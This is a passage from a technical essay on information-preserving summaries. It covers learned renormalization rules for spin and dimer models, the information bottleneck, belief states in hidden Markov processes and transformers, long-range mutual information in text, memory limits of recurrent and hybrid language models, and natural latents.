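Majority vote was a physicist's guess, but Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017), in *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, looked for a way to find such rules from samples alone. They divide the grid into a block V, a buffer around it, and an environment E beyond the buffer. A rule turns the block into a few new variables H, and they choose the rule that maximises the mutual information I(H; E). Without the buffer, a rule could score well by preserving details that only affect neighbouring spins.

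The distributions are too large to handle as tables, so the method approximates them with restricted Boltzmann machines. Such a network has a visible layer and a hidden layer of two-valued units. The probability of a joint state is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum, whose terms are the individual units and the products of one visible and one hidden unit. Each round has four stages:

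1. A standard simulation produces sample arrangements of the magnet.
2. Two of these networks learn to approximate the distributions of (V, E) and of V alone.
3. A third network defines the rule. Each output is up or down with a probability that depends on a weighted sum of the block's spins, and training adjusts the weights to increase the estimated information about E.
4. The program applies the finished rule to every block. The coarse samples then become the input for the next round, with new networks.

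Two shortcuts limit what the program maximises. Its estimate replaces the logarithm of an average with the average of a logarithm, which can only make the estimate smaller. If the error differs from rule to rule, training could select the wrong one. The program also uses only a window three times as wide as the block. For a 2 × 2 block, the buffer and the environment must both fit within two spins on each side, so the "distant" spins are very close to the block in the first round. Later rounds reach further because each new spin covers a larger area.

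### What the network learned

For a 2 × 2 Ising block with one output, the network gave all four spins equal weight, which is the majority rule. With four outputs, which are enough to keep every spin, it assigned one output to each. With blocks of 4 × 4 and 6 × 6, it put most of the weight on the edge of the block. This makes sense because the interior can affect the outside only through the edge.

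The second system, the dimer model, is harder because its good summaries do not resemble its parts. Short bars cover links of a grid so that each grid point belongs to exactly one bar, and every such covering is equally probable. The individual bars are poor variables for describing long distances, so physicists convert each covering into a landscape of heights, whose slopes behave like an electric field. The average of this field over a large area is what matters at a distance.

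Koch-Janusz and Ringel gave their program samples of coverings without this conversion. For an 8 × 8 area and two outputs, the learned weights picked out the vertical field and the sum of the vertical and horizontal fields. The researchers had also added pairs of extra spins that were strongly linked to each other and to nothing else, and the network gave these spins a weight of zero.

An ordinary restricted Boltzmann machine, trained to reproduce the same samples, learned the useless pairs first. Given enough hidden units to cover all the pairs, it then learned patterns of bars, but in most of them the average field is zero. Principal component analysis failed in the same way with the strong local vibration. In 2014 Mehta and Schwab claimed an exact correspondence between the renormalization group and deep learning. The dimer model is a counterexample to that claim in general, because the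 same kind of network keeps or discards the long-range variable depending on what we train it to do.

More recent networks can produce similar errors without any added noise. Kim trained networks to generate Ising samples and varied how many spins they could use at once. Models with windows of 8 and 256 spins both matched the exact energy and specific heat. But at the critical temperature, the correlation between spins fell too quickly with distance r when the window was 8, while with 256 it followed r^(−1/4) to large distances. Energy depends only on neighbouring spins, so it is a poor check on long-range information. *LRIM*, a benchmark presented in 2026, uses a version of the Ising model to set prediction tasks that provably depend on distant parts of a graph.

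### The critical temperature and the exponent

Koch-Janusz and Ringel also repeated their procedure on Ising grids of 128 × 128 spins, for up to four steps. Each step halves both the width of the grid and the correlation length, measured in the new spacing. After each step, a magnet slightly above the critical temperature therefore behaves like a hotter one, and a magnet slightly below it behaves like a colder one. A magnet's behavior stays the same only at the critical temperature, where the correlation length is infinite.

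To measure this, they needed to estimate the temperature of the coarse grids. They recorded how the estimated mutual information varied with temperature in the first step, then used that curve to infer an effective temperature in later steps. Estimating the temperature from correlations between spins gave similar results. The point where the temperatures began to diverge gave the critical temperature to within 1%.

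How fast they move apart gives the exponent ν in ξ ∝ |T − T_c|^(−ν), where T_c is the critical temperature. (This ν is unrelated to the field strength above.) The exact value is 1, so the distance from the critical temperature should double at each step. The program's estimate was 1.0 ± 0.15, which corresponds to a factor between 1.8 and 2.3 per step. This estimate is rough, and the researchers say it could be improved with more samples (they had 5,000 per temperature) or a larger grid, which their code could not process in reasonable time.

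These results are good evidence that the method can find a known summary without being told what it is. But the researchers still chose the size of the blocks and the number and type of outputs. They also tested the method on systems whose answers they could recognise. For an unfamiliar material, it would be harder to tell a meaningful pattern of weights from a failure of training.

### Information and the range of interactions

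The network was trained to keep information, but the renormalization group needs a coarse magnet with simple interactions. Lenggenhager, Gökmen and colleagues (2018) proved in *Optimal Renormalization Group Transformation from Information Theory* that keeping information can guarantee simple interactions.

The argument starts with a chain of blocks in which only neighbouring blocks interact. For a block V, the two neighbouring blocks form the buffer, and everything beyond them forms the left and right environments, which are independent of each other given V. If H, the new spins computed from V, keeps all the information V has about the environments, then H is a sufficient statistic for them, so they are also independent given H. The new spins on the left are computed from the left environment alone, and those on the right from the right environment alone, so no interaction directly couples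 the two groups across H. The same holds for every block, so the range of the interactions does not increase. In higher dimensions, a whole layer of blocks takes the place of V.

In practice, a single two-valued output can rarely hold all the information. The researchers therefore compared every rule of a certain kind for replacing two spins of an Ising chain, v₁ and v₂, with a single spin, using weak coupling (K = 0.1) and a buffer of one spin. Decimation, which copies one of the two spins, kept the most information and produced only nearest-neighbour interactions. A majority vote with ties broken at random kept the least information of any rule that depended strongly on the two spins, and it created longer-range and four-spin interactions.

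At weak coupling, the information between two spins is roughly half the square of their correlation. By this estimate, decimation keeps about 50% of the block's information about its environment, and the majority vote keeps about 30%. Decimation loses half because v₁ borders the left side and v₂ borders the right. But the remaining spin still separates the two sides completely, so the interactions stay short-range. Keeping all the information is therefore sufficient but not necessary for short-range interactions. For rules that keep only part of it, Lenggenhager and colleagues have no general theorem and rely on examples such as this one.

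On a square grid, majority vote keeps more information than decimation, the reverse of their ranking in a chain. In a chain, the two spins in a block face different environments and often disagree. Their sum, v₁ + v₂, has three possible values and can hold up to 1.58 bits, more than a single spin, but a two-valued output cannot record a tie. In a square block, all four spins border the same connected environment, so they agree more often and their average carries more information about it. In a small model with four spins attached to one shared environment, majority vote kept more information than decimation at every coupling the researchers tried.

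They also considered magnets whose couplings vary irregularly from place to place, as in many real materials. Coarse-graining usually makes neighbouring couplings depend on one another, which complicates every later step. In a chain of 16 spins with some links missing at random, the coarse-graining rule that kept the most information left the new couplings independent.

### Keeping short-range information instead

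Bertoni and Renes (2021) argue in *Minimizing couplings in renormalization by preserving short-range mutual information* for keeping information about the block's immediate boundary. If the aim is to avoid unwanted interactions, this may be better than maximising long-range information.

Let A be the block, A′ the new spin, B the boundary and C everything further out. Replacing A cannot create an interaction within C or between A′ and C, because B still stands in between. The only possible new interactions are within B. In a chain, B consists of a left part B_L and a right part B_R, and

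I(B_L; B_R | A′) ≤ I(A; B) − I(A′; B).

The right-hand side is the information about the boundary that the rule discards. The inequality holds because B_L and B_R are independent once we know all of A. Any dependence that remains when we know only A′ must come from details of A that the rule left out. A rule that discards less information about the boundary therefore gives a tighter upper bound on the new interactions.

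This criterion depends only on the block and its boundary, and for small blocks we can try every rule. We need to consider only deterministic rules, because randomness never increases the maximum information a rule can achieve. A 2 × 2 block has 16 arrangements, and assigning each to up or down gives 2¹⁶ = 65,536 rules. Bertoni and Renes evaluated all of them for the square-grid Ising model over a wide range of temperatures.

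| Temperature, as a multiple of the critical value | Best rule for keeping boundary information |
|---|---|
| Above 2.8 | Copy one spin |
| 1.6 to 2.8 | Majority, with one chosen spin deciding ties |
| 1 to 1.6 | Majority, with every tie going in the same fixed direction |
| 0.95 to 1 | Majority, with ties going in the direction of the overall magnetisation |
| Below 0.95 | Separate one of the two uniform arrangements from the other fifteen |

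Near the critical temperature, decimation did badly, as physicists already knew. More surprisingly, a majority vote that settled ties at random was also far from the best. Six of the 16 arrangements are ties, so how a rule handles them matters. Koch-Janusz and Ringel's network learned equal weights, which also settle ties at random. By the argument about random choices, some deterministic rule would do at least as well on their criterion too.

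Maximising I(A′; C) selects what is useful for predicting distant spins, while maximising I(A′; B) limits the interactions that coarse-graining can create. A′ carries information about C only through B, so I(A′; C) ≤ I(A′; B). Raising the long-range information therefore raises the lower bound on the short-range information. Bertoni and Renes leave open the question of when the two criteria lead to the same rule.

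The short-range and long-range criteria can favor different outputs. Suppose one spin in the block is tightly linked to a single spin in the boundary, and neither affects anything else. Copying the block spin would raise an output's score on the short-range criterion but not on the long-range one. Leaving it out also creates no new interactions, because a link to one boundary spin cannot connect two parts of the boundary. The inequality gives only an upper limit, which can be loose. Decimation of a chain loses half of the information but creates no new interaction. The long-range criterion is the natural one for a summary meant for use at a distance, while the short-range criterion matters mainly for limiting the computation needed in later steps.

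### The information bottleneck

Koch-Janusz and Ringel fixed the number of outputs in advance. The information bottleneck, a method that Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced, lets the size vary by putting a price on storage. It looks for the encoding H of data V that minimises

I(V; H) − β I(H; E).

The first term is the amount of information H stores about V. The second is the useful part, the information H stores about another variable E, multiplied by a weight β. When β is at most 1, storing information never improves the objective, because H cannot contain more information about E than about V. As β increases, the best encoding stays empty until β reaches a threshold, where it starts to track one feature. Further features appear at higher thresholds.

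For jointly Gaussian variables, these features are the weighted sums that give the canonical correlations ρᵢ, and the i-th feature appears when β exceeds 1/ρᵢ². A feature with a correlation of 0.9 is worth recording once β exceeds about 1.2, and one with a correlation of 0.1 only once β exceeds 100.

Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory*, asked which feature comes first in a magnet at its critical temperature. Physicists rank local quantities by their scaling dimension, Δ. A quantity's correlation with itself falls with distance as r^(−2Δ), so the quantities with the smallest Δ matter most at large scales. In the two-dimensional Ising model, magnetisation has Δ = 1/8, which gives the r^(−1/4) above, while energy density has Δ = 1.

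They considered a magnet wrapped around a long cylinder of circumference L, with a buffer of length b between V and E. If the buffer is long, the best encoding depends on V only through the quantity with the smallest scaling dimension. This quantity first appears when

1/β ≈ exp(−4πΔb/L).

If the buffer is as long as the circumference, the right-hand side is 0.21 for magnetisation, so the encoding begins to track it when β is about 4.8. For energy density, the right-hand side is 0.0000035. A long buffer therefore separates the features sharply, for the same reason that the higher moments of a star cluster disappear with distance. Magnetisation comes first in both the information-theoretic and the physical ranking.

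The derivation is general, but Gordon and colleagues checked it numerically by solving the bottleneck equations for a critical Ising cylinder only three spins around. The encoding was random below the predicted threshold and depended on the magnetisation at the edge of V above it, in close agreement with the theory. They report that all the thresholds can be calculated exactly for a Gaussian field, which is a continuous system. For much larger inputs, they point to a companion algorithm, RSMI-NE, which uses deep networks to estimate the mutual information. Like the original method, RSMI-NE fixes the number of outputs instead of β, so the user still has to decide how long the summary should be.

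## Text and other sequences: what a predictor must keep of the past

In a sequence of symbols, distance is measured in time, and the two regions are the past and the future. Anyone predicting the sequence as it arrives has to summarise the past before finding out which parts will matter. For some processes, a few numbers summarise the past exactly, however long it gets. Ordinary text apparently has no such summary, which limits what a language model with a fixed amount of memory can do.

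### Belief states

A hidden Markov process is a machine with internal states that nobody observes. At each step it emits a symbol and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. The current state is therefore a Markov blanket between the past and the future. An observer who sees only the symbols can work out the probability of each state, and this list of probabilities is the *belief state*.

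Write η for the belief state, as a row of numbers. Let T⁽ˣ⁾ be a table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a machine in state i emits x and moves to state j. When the observer sees x, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ 1),

where 1 stands for a column of ones. The denominator is the probability that the observer gave to x beforehand.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a process that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a coin flip. The process has three states, Zero, One and Random, named for what comes next. An observer who starts at an unknown point gives each state a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first two symbols are 1 and 0.

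1. Zero cannot emit a 1. One always does and moves to Random, which contributes 1/3. Random does so half the time and moves to Zero, which contributes 1/6. Dividing by the total of 1/2 gives a belief of 1/3 for Zero, 0 for One and 2/3 for Random.
2. Zero always emits a 0 and moves to One, which contributes 1/3. Random does so half the time and moves to Zero, which also contributes 1/3. Dividing by the total of 2/3 gives 1/2 for Zero, 1/2 for One and 0 for Random.

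The next symbol then reveals the state completely, since only Zero can emit a 0 and only One can emit a 1.

The belief state is a sufficient summary because the probability of any future x₁, x₂, …, xₙ is

P(x₁x₂…xₙ | past) = η T⁽ˣ¹⁾ T⁽ˣ²⁾ … T⁽ˣⁿ⁾ 1,

a formula that *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) gives in a slightly more general form. The past enters only through η. Two pasts that lead to the same belief therefore give the same probabilities for every future, and the observer can update the belief without going back to the earlier symbols.

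Keeping only the probabilities for the next symbol would not be enough. After either 10 or 01, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But after 01 the machine is certainly in Random, so the symbol after next must be 0, while after 10 it is 1 with probability 3/4.

With m hidden states, the summary has m numbers and an update takes about m² multiplications. The summary keeps everything needed to predict any future moment, so it does well on all four tests, provided the tables T⁽ˣ⁾ are already known and m is not too large.

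### Causal states

The belief state depends on which machine we assume, and many machines can produce the same sequence. Computational mechanics, a theory of prediction that grew out of the study of chaotic systems, avoids this dependence by grouping together all pasts that give the same probabilities for the future. *Inferring Kernel ε-Machines* (2024) defines the *causal states* as these groups. In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that the causal states are the unique smallest set of states that predicts as well as possible. The causal states and the transitions between them make up the process's ε-machine.

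Two pasts with the same belief state always belong to the same causal state. The reverse can fail if the machine has redundant parts. Suppose we add a second copy of Zero that behaves exactly like the first. An observer could then divide the probability between the copies in many ways without changing any prediction. Each division is a different belief state, but they all correspond to the same causal state.

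The repeating process has seven belief states. In three of them, the observer is certain of the process's current state, and once that happens it cycles through these three forever. The other four, including the uniform starting belief and both beliefs in the example, occur only during the first few symbols. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) calls states *recurrent* if they keep coming back and *transient* if they occur only while an observer is still synchronising with the process.

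Predicting a process can require far more states than producing it. Mess3, another process that Shai and colleagues used, has three hidden states and three symbols, but an observer never becomes certain of the hidden state and can reach infinitely many beliefs about it. These beliefs form a fractal when plotted in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. Two numbers are enough to locate a belief in the triangle, but writing them exactly could take infinitely many digits. A rounded belief predicts almost as well, since older symbols affect the belief less and less.

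### A fractal inside a transformer

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, has a list of numbers for each position in a sequence. Each layer adds its results to this list, called the residual stream. Training adjusts the network to predict the next symbol and gives it no direct information about hidden states.

In 2024 Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on Mess3 sequences and looked for the belief state in the 64 activations of its final residual stream. They used linear regression to predict the three belief probabilities from these activations. The predictions reproduced the fractal closely, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

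Regression can find patterns that are not there, so they ran several controls. A map fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. The fractal appeared gradually during training, which rules out the architecture as its source. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression sent every point to the centre of the triangle.

Results on Mess3 can't distinguish a network that stores belief states from one that stores only next-symbol probabilities, because in Mess3 those probabilities determine the belief state. The researchers therefore also used a process that emits two coin flips followed by a symbol that indicates whether they differed. It has 36 belief states, many with identical next-symbol probabilities. The distances between the network's representations of these states matched the distances between the belief states with an R² of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect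 fit, compared with 0.31 for the distances between next-symbol probabilities.

For this process, the regression recovered the full geometry only when it used all the layers together. Shai and colleagues explain that the last layer needs only the next-symbol probabilities, so distinctions between pasts that matter only for later symbols can disappear before that layer. The network still needs those distinctions somewhere, because two pasts that give the same probabilities for the next symbol may give different ones for the symbol after it.

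The cross-covariance method fails on the same process. No two symbols in the process are correlated, so every covariance between a past symbol and a future symbol is zero, although any two symbols in a group of three determine the third. The transformer first computes nonlinear functions of the symbols, and the belief state is a linear function of the results.

Updating a belief is also nonlinear, because Bayes' rule involves division. Suppose an observer of the repeating process thinks Zero and Random are equally likely and then sees a 0. Zero always emits a 0 and Random does so half the time, so the new belief is 2/3 for One, which follows Zero, and 1/3 for Zero, which follows Random. Averaging the two separate updates would give 1/2 for each. A linear readout can therefore show that a network contains the belief state without showing how the network computes it. Shai and colleagues did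 not look for a circuit that performs the updates. They mention a transformer with hand-picked weights that predicts the coin-flip process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Good prediction therefore doesn't require linearity, which is an empirical finding about training.

### From small networks to language models

The 2024 experiments used networks trained only on sequences from processes with three to five hidden states. According to *Transformers learn factored representations*, Piotrowski et al. and Riechers et al. reported more cases of the same geometry in 2025. That year, Dai et al. found that ordinary language models can predict hidden Markov sequences from a prompt alone.

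Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) combined the two lines of work in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They gave six openly available language models, with no extra training, sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov processes. The researchers had designed 30 of the processes themselves, so the models had probably never seen those. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. The researchers fitted a linear map on 1,000 of the last 5,000 positions in each sequence and tested it on the other 4,000. In the best layer, R² ranged from 0.83 to 0.99 across models and processes.

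These figures need careful interpretation because the main model has 4,096 activations per position, and a linear map on that many numbers can recover a great deal from the last few letters alone. When the researchers used sequences in which each letter depended only on the one before, R² was still surprisingly high for three of the four families of processes. The differences between conditions are better evidence. The advantage of activations over next-letter probabilities was close to what the theory predicts for each process, with correlations between 0.85 and 1.00.

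Balcells and colleagues also changed the activations directly, replacing the part of the residual stream that represented the current belief with a different belief over the last ten letters. The model's predictions then moved towards those appropriate to the new belief, while inserting a random belief had no such effect. Since the next-letter probabilities are a linear function of the belief, this result could come from just the part of the belief that determines those probabilities. In a further test, the researchers changed the belief while keeping those probabilities fixed. The change carried over into later layers, but they say its effect on predictions further ahead remains unresolved. They had also selected processes that the models predicted well, and some results were weaker in the smallest model.

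*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) uses text that is closer to ordinary language. A hidden variable with eight states steered one language model as it wrote documents, and a second model was trained on the documents without access to the first. A linear map recovered the belief about the hidden variable from the second model's activations, though this belief was noisier than the best possible observer's. Here too the researchers knew the hidden states because they had built the process, and nobody has a list of such states for English.

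### How much one half of a text tells about the other

A hidden Markov process with m states can pass at most log₂ m bits from the past to the future, since everything has to go through the current state. For the repeating process this is 1.58 bits, however long the sequence. If a coin's bias is unknown, we learn more about it as we see more flips, and the information that n flips carry about the next n grows roughly as ½ log₂ n. One running total is still enough, but it needs more digits as n grows. William Bialek and colleagues argued that this logarithmic growth is characteristic of sources with a finite number of parameters, and that no such model can produce growth as a power of the length.

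To see which case applies to text, Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025), in *L²M*, took passages of L tokens (words or pieces of words) and split each into a first half X and a second half Y. They wanted the mutual information I(X; Y), but there are far too many possible passages to count. They therefore used a language model's probabilities, q, as a stand-in for the true ones and calculated the average of

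log q(Y | X) − log q(Y),

which is how much better the model predicts the second half after reading the first.

The second term is inaccurate when Y begins mid-sentence, because the model treats whatever it reads first as the start of a text. The researchers reduced this error by using counts of token pairs in the data to correct the probability of Y's first two tokens. They also tried an estimator that avoids log q(Y) and instead compares how well X predicts its own second half with how well it predicts second halves taken from other passages.

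The estimates used Llama 3.1 405B on Wikipedia and books published before 1919. With both estimators, the information I(X; Y) shared between the two halves of a passage grew approximately as L^β, where L is the passage's length, over thousands of tokens. A later review of these results gives β between about 0.57 and 0.76, depending on the text, model and estimator. If β is 0.7, the halves of a passage ten times longer share about five times as much information.

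Neither estimate is a guaranteed bound. Chen and colleagues think both estimates are too low for long passages, because it is harder for a model to use a distant first half well than to predict the second half alone. Two other models, Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek V3 Base, gave lower values at long lengths. The true exponent may therefore be higher than the measured one.

Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, extended the measurements to much longer documents, of up to about 131,000 tokens. Using four models and 500 documents of each type, they found exponents of 0.60 to 0.66 for historical books and 0.56 to 0.63 for scientific documents. They also measured how much doubling the context from C to 2C bytes improves the prediction of a short passage. If this gain falls as C^(−η), a future of length C gains about C × C^(−η) in total,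 so β should equal 1 − η. The estimates of η from the gain and from β differed consistently, but only by about 0.06. With η = 0.3, each doubling improves prediction 81% as much as the previous one, and the eleventh improves it an eighth as much as the first.

Shuffling the chunks of context reduced the information, even though the words within each chunk stayed together and the chunk nearest the prediction stayed in place. So the order of distant text matters as well as its vocabulary. Computer code and formal proofs did not follow a single power law, which suggests the pattern depends on the kind of sequence.

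The form of the growth in text is not completely settled. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) finds that other measures of entropy fit a power of the logarithm at testable lengths. These are different quantities, so the results do not directly conflict, but the form of growth matters for extrapolation because a logarithm doubles between a thousand and a million tokens, while L^0.6 grows 63-fold.

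### Two words and two halves

Researchers had long measured a simpler quantity, the information between two words or characters a distance d apart, which falls as d grows. For natural languages, *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) gives about 2 bits at distance 1 and 0.1 to 0.5 bits at distance 512. This decline is compatible with the growth in information between the two halves of a text, because longer halves contain more pairs and combinations of words.

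The information shared by two distant symbols doesn't determine the information shared by the two halves of a sequence, or vice versa. Chen and colleagues give the example of a text that repeats one random token forever. With a vocabulary of 50,000, any two tokens share 15.6 bits at every distance, but the two halves also share only 15.6 bits, and a predictor has to remember only one token. In the coin-flip process, no two symbols share any information, but the halves do. Chen and colleagues also constructed two families of Gaussian sequences in which the information between single variables declines with distance by the same power law. In one family, the information between halves grows as a power of the length. In the other, it grows only as the logarithm of the length, as in a one-dimensional magnet at its critical point. A slow decline in the information between pairs of words is therefore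 poor evidence about how large a summary of the past has to be.

### A lower limit on memory

Everything a model uses from the past must pass through its stored state and the current token. If the state consists of D numbers of limited precision, the state and token together can carry at most a constant times D, plus the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model that captures all the information shared between the two halves of a text needs a state that grows at least as fast as L^β. They call this the L²M condition.

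A transformer meets this condition automatically because its key-value cache grows in proportion to L. The attention layers store two lists of numbers in this cache for every token, a key and a value, and use all of them at each step. Recurrent networks and state-space models such as Mamba process text token by token and keep a state of fixed size, so they must eventually fail the condition as L grows, unless the models are made larger.

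Chen and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 and Mamba models on 4,096-token passages from books. A 125-million-parameter GPT-2 and a 130-million-parameter Mamba did about equally well early in a passage, but GPT-2 did better later. A 790-million-parameter Mamba did better than a 355-million-parameter GPT-2 early on, but the gap had closed by the end of the passage.

The direction agrees with the theory, but the sizes do not suggest that these states were full. For passages of 4,096 tokens, Chen and colleagues' fits with unequal splits give roughly 1,800 to 2,400 bits. A common design stores a table of 128 × 128 numbers in each *head*, one of several units that work in parallel within a layer. At 16 bits per number, one head can hold 262,144 bits, more than a hundred times as much. By the same fits, a text would need over a million tokens to fill it.

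One reason for the discrepancy is that the mutual information can be far smaller than the summary needed to use it. Suppose a text lists 1,000 people with random seven-digit telephone numbers and later repeats one person's number, chosen at random. The list and the repetition share only about 23 bits, the information in one number. But a reader who doesn't know which number will be repeated has to remember all of them, about 23,000 bits. The L²M condition is based on the 23 bits, so a model can satisfy it easily and still fail to repeat the number.

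The amount of shared information also limits how literally belief states can be used for text. To pass on 2,000 bits, a hidden Markov machine needs at least 2²⁰⁰⁰ states, and the belief state would list a probability for each one. A model could represent that list only if it had some structure. For example, if the hidden state consisted of 2,000 separate yes-or-no facts, and the observer's beliefs about them were independent, 2,000 probabilities would be enough. As its title indicates, *Transformers learn factored representations* is about how trained networks compress beliefs in this way.

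### Copying and recall

Copying is the clearest case in which no short summary exists. Each token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes log₂ 50,000 = 15.6 bits, so 1,000 arbitrary tokens take about 15,600 bits. A state of 15,000 bits has 2¹⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible values, far fewer than the number of possible texts. Many texts must therefore lead to the same state, and the model can reproduce at most one of them correctly. If all texts are equally likely, its chance of success is below 2⁻⁶⁰⁰, regardless of training.

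*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves that a two-layer transformer can copy strings of exponential length, while any model with a fixed-size state fails once the strings are long enough. In the paper's experiments, pretrained transformers were much better than state-space models at copying text and retrieving facts from it.

The usual limit comes well before the state runs out of bits, because of how these models store information. In *linear attention*, which includes many recent recurrent designs, each token produces a key k, a value v and a query q. *SinkState* (2026) gives the basic rule for updating the state H and reading from it:

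Hₜ = αHₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ,  yₜ = Hₜqₜ.

The number α is slightly less than 1, so old entries fade. With α = 0.99, an entry has lost more than 99% of its strength after 500 tokens.

If we ignore the fading, the state is a sum of simple pieces like those in a singular value decomposition. When all the keys have length 1 and are perpendicular, a query equal to one key returns exactly the value stored with it, since every other term is zero. But a 128-dimensional space can contain at most 128 perpendicular keys. With more keys than that, a query also returns parts of other values. If the keys point in random directions, the typical overlap between two of them is 1/√128, or about 0.09, and after 128 entries the combined interference is about as large as the value we want. *What Broke & Why* (2026) likewise puts the capacity of such a head at about 128 associations. Gated DeltaNet, a newer variant, reduces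 the interference by partly erasing what the state already holds under a key before writing a new value there.

*Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) measured this capacity in models of practical size. The number of associations a model could recall grew roughly in proportion to the size of its state, while changing the number of parameters or the layout of the state made comparatively little difference. Copying followed a similar pattern. However, the models reached this performance only when trained directly on recall, and ordinary training on text did not reliably produce it. Poor recall in a language model is therefore partly due to its training and not only to the limited size of its state.

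### Hybrid models

Many recent models combine the two kinds of memory. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, has 24 layers with a fixed-size state and 8 with full attention, so its cache grows with the length of the text in only a quarter of the layers. This saves a lot of memory because a cache soon outgrows a fixed state. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) gives a formula by which a linear-attention head of dimension 128 stores 128² + 128 = 16,512 numbers. An attention head that stores a key and a value of the same dimension for each token exceeds this after 65 tokens.

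A few attention layers can restore much of the lost recall, according to earlier work reviewed in *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026). *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) tests what each component contributes by having a hybrid model read a text, then answer a question with only the attention cache or only the recurrent state, resetting the other. It concludes that the recurrent state does not work as a memory in which the model can look up particular items. This is consistent with the state's design, which adds all the tokens into one running summary and keeps no separate entry for each position (*Just Let Linear States Forget the Distant Past*, 2026).

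The recurrent layers still contribute to retrieval. *Who Asks, Who Answers* describes them as building the query, with the attention layers then finding the answer. A summary of recent text may be enough to work out what to look for, even if it no longer contains the item itself.

Hybrids do not appear to lose much long-range information overall. In Lufkin and colleagues' measurements on books, the information between halves grew with an exponent of 0.66 for Qwen3.5-9B, a hybrid, and 0.65 for Llama-3.1-8B, which uses full attention in every layer. The comparison is rough because the models also differ in their training and in other ways.

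Chen and colleagues ask whether an architecture could store only as much as the L²M condition requires. With an exponent of 0.65, a text 16 times as long would need about 6 times as much memory, while a full cache would need 16 times as much. The smaller memory might be enough to predict most of an ordinary book, but it would not let a reader look up whichever number they might need in the telephone list.

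## Coin flips and two observers: when a summary is the same for everyone

Two machines with different hidden states can produce the same sequence, so two people who predict it equally well may explain it with different latent variables. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularised the general problem that models can agree on every testable prediction and still have completely different internal structures. Yet people understand one another's words, and small children learn new ones from a handful of examples. Wentworth and Lorell therefore ask when one observer can be sure that her latent variable is a function of another observer's, whatever variable he uses.

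### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose that Alice and Bob make identical predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, using different latent variables.

A latent Λ *mediates* between the observations X₁ and X₂ if they are independent given Λ. If this holds only approximately, the error is I(X₁; X₂ | Λ), the information they still share once Λ is known. A variable R is *redundant* if either observation alone determines it, so that R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). If this holds only approximately, the errors are H(R | X₁) and H(R | X₂), the uncertainty about R that remains after seeing one observation.

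A *natural latent* satisfies both conditions. For two well-separated chunks of gas in equilibrium, the temperature is approximately a natural latent. We can measure it with a thermometer in either chunk, and once we know it, we can learn nothing more about the molecules in one chunk from those in the other. A variable can also satisfy one condition without the other. Any small patch in a photograph of a red bicycle may reveal that the bicycle is red, but the patches also share the lighting, so the colour is redundant without mediating. X₁ always mediates, because someone who already knows X₁ can't learn anything more about X₂ from it, but it is redundant only if X₂ determines it.

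### Any mediator determines any redundant variable

Let Λ be a mediator and R a redundant variable. The exact case takes four steps.

1. Fix a value λ of the mediator. Given λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too.
2. Let p be the probability that R has some value r, given λ. Since both functions always equal R, p is also the probability that both of them equal r.
3. By independence, that probability is p × p. So p = p², which means that p is either 0 or 1.
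4. R therefore has only one possible value for each λ, which makes it a function of Λ.

*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, an earlier post with a short proof by diagrams, compares the mediator to a pipe. If the same information is present at both ends of the pipe, and the pipe is the only connection between them, it must have gone through the pipe.

The approximate version needs two inequalities:

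H(R | Λ) ≤ I(R; X₁ | Λ) + H(R | X₁),

I(R; X₁ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(R | X₂).

The first holds because learning X₁ leaves at most H(R | X₁) of uncertainty about R. The second holds because X₂ nearly determines R, so X₁ can't reveal much more about R than it reveals about X₂. Together they give

H(R | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(R | X₁) + H(R | X₂).

The uncertainty about R given Λ is therefore at most the sum of the three errors.

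### When Alice's variable is a function of Bob's

A natural latent therefore has three properties. Because it is redundant, every mediator determines it, so it is the smallest mediator (*minimality*). Because it is also a mediator, it determines every redundant variable, so it is the largest redundant variable (*maximality*). Any two natural latents determine each other, so they contain the same information (*uniqueness*).

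If Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of X₁ and X₂ and both of their latents mediate, then by the translation theorem Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's if and only if hers is a natural latent. The "if" part is minimality. For the "only if" part, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since both mediate. Alice's latent has to be a function of his in either case, so it must be computable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

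The guarantee holds only if Alice and Bob divide the world into X₁ and X₂ in the same way and Bob's latent explains everything X₁ and X₂ have in common. Even then, they still have to find out which words refer to which latents. A natural latent also doesn't always exist, and an exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ are independent given the value of a deterministic constraint between them.

Wentworth and Lorell also expect natural latents to appear in many kinds of minds, for reasons beyond the theorem. A system that must pass its predictions through a narrow channel benefits from using the smallest mediator. A system that must cope with losing any single input benefits from variables it can recover from the remaining inputs.

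### Two batches of 1,000 flips

Wentworth and Lorell use the example of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and records the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips.

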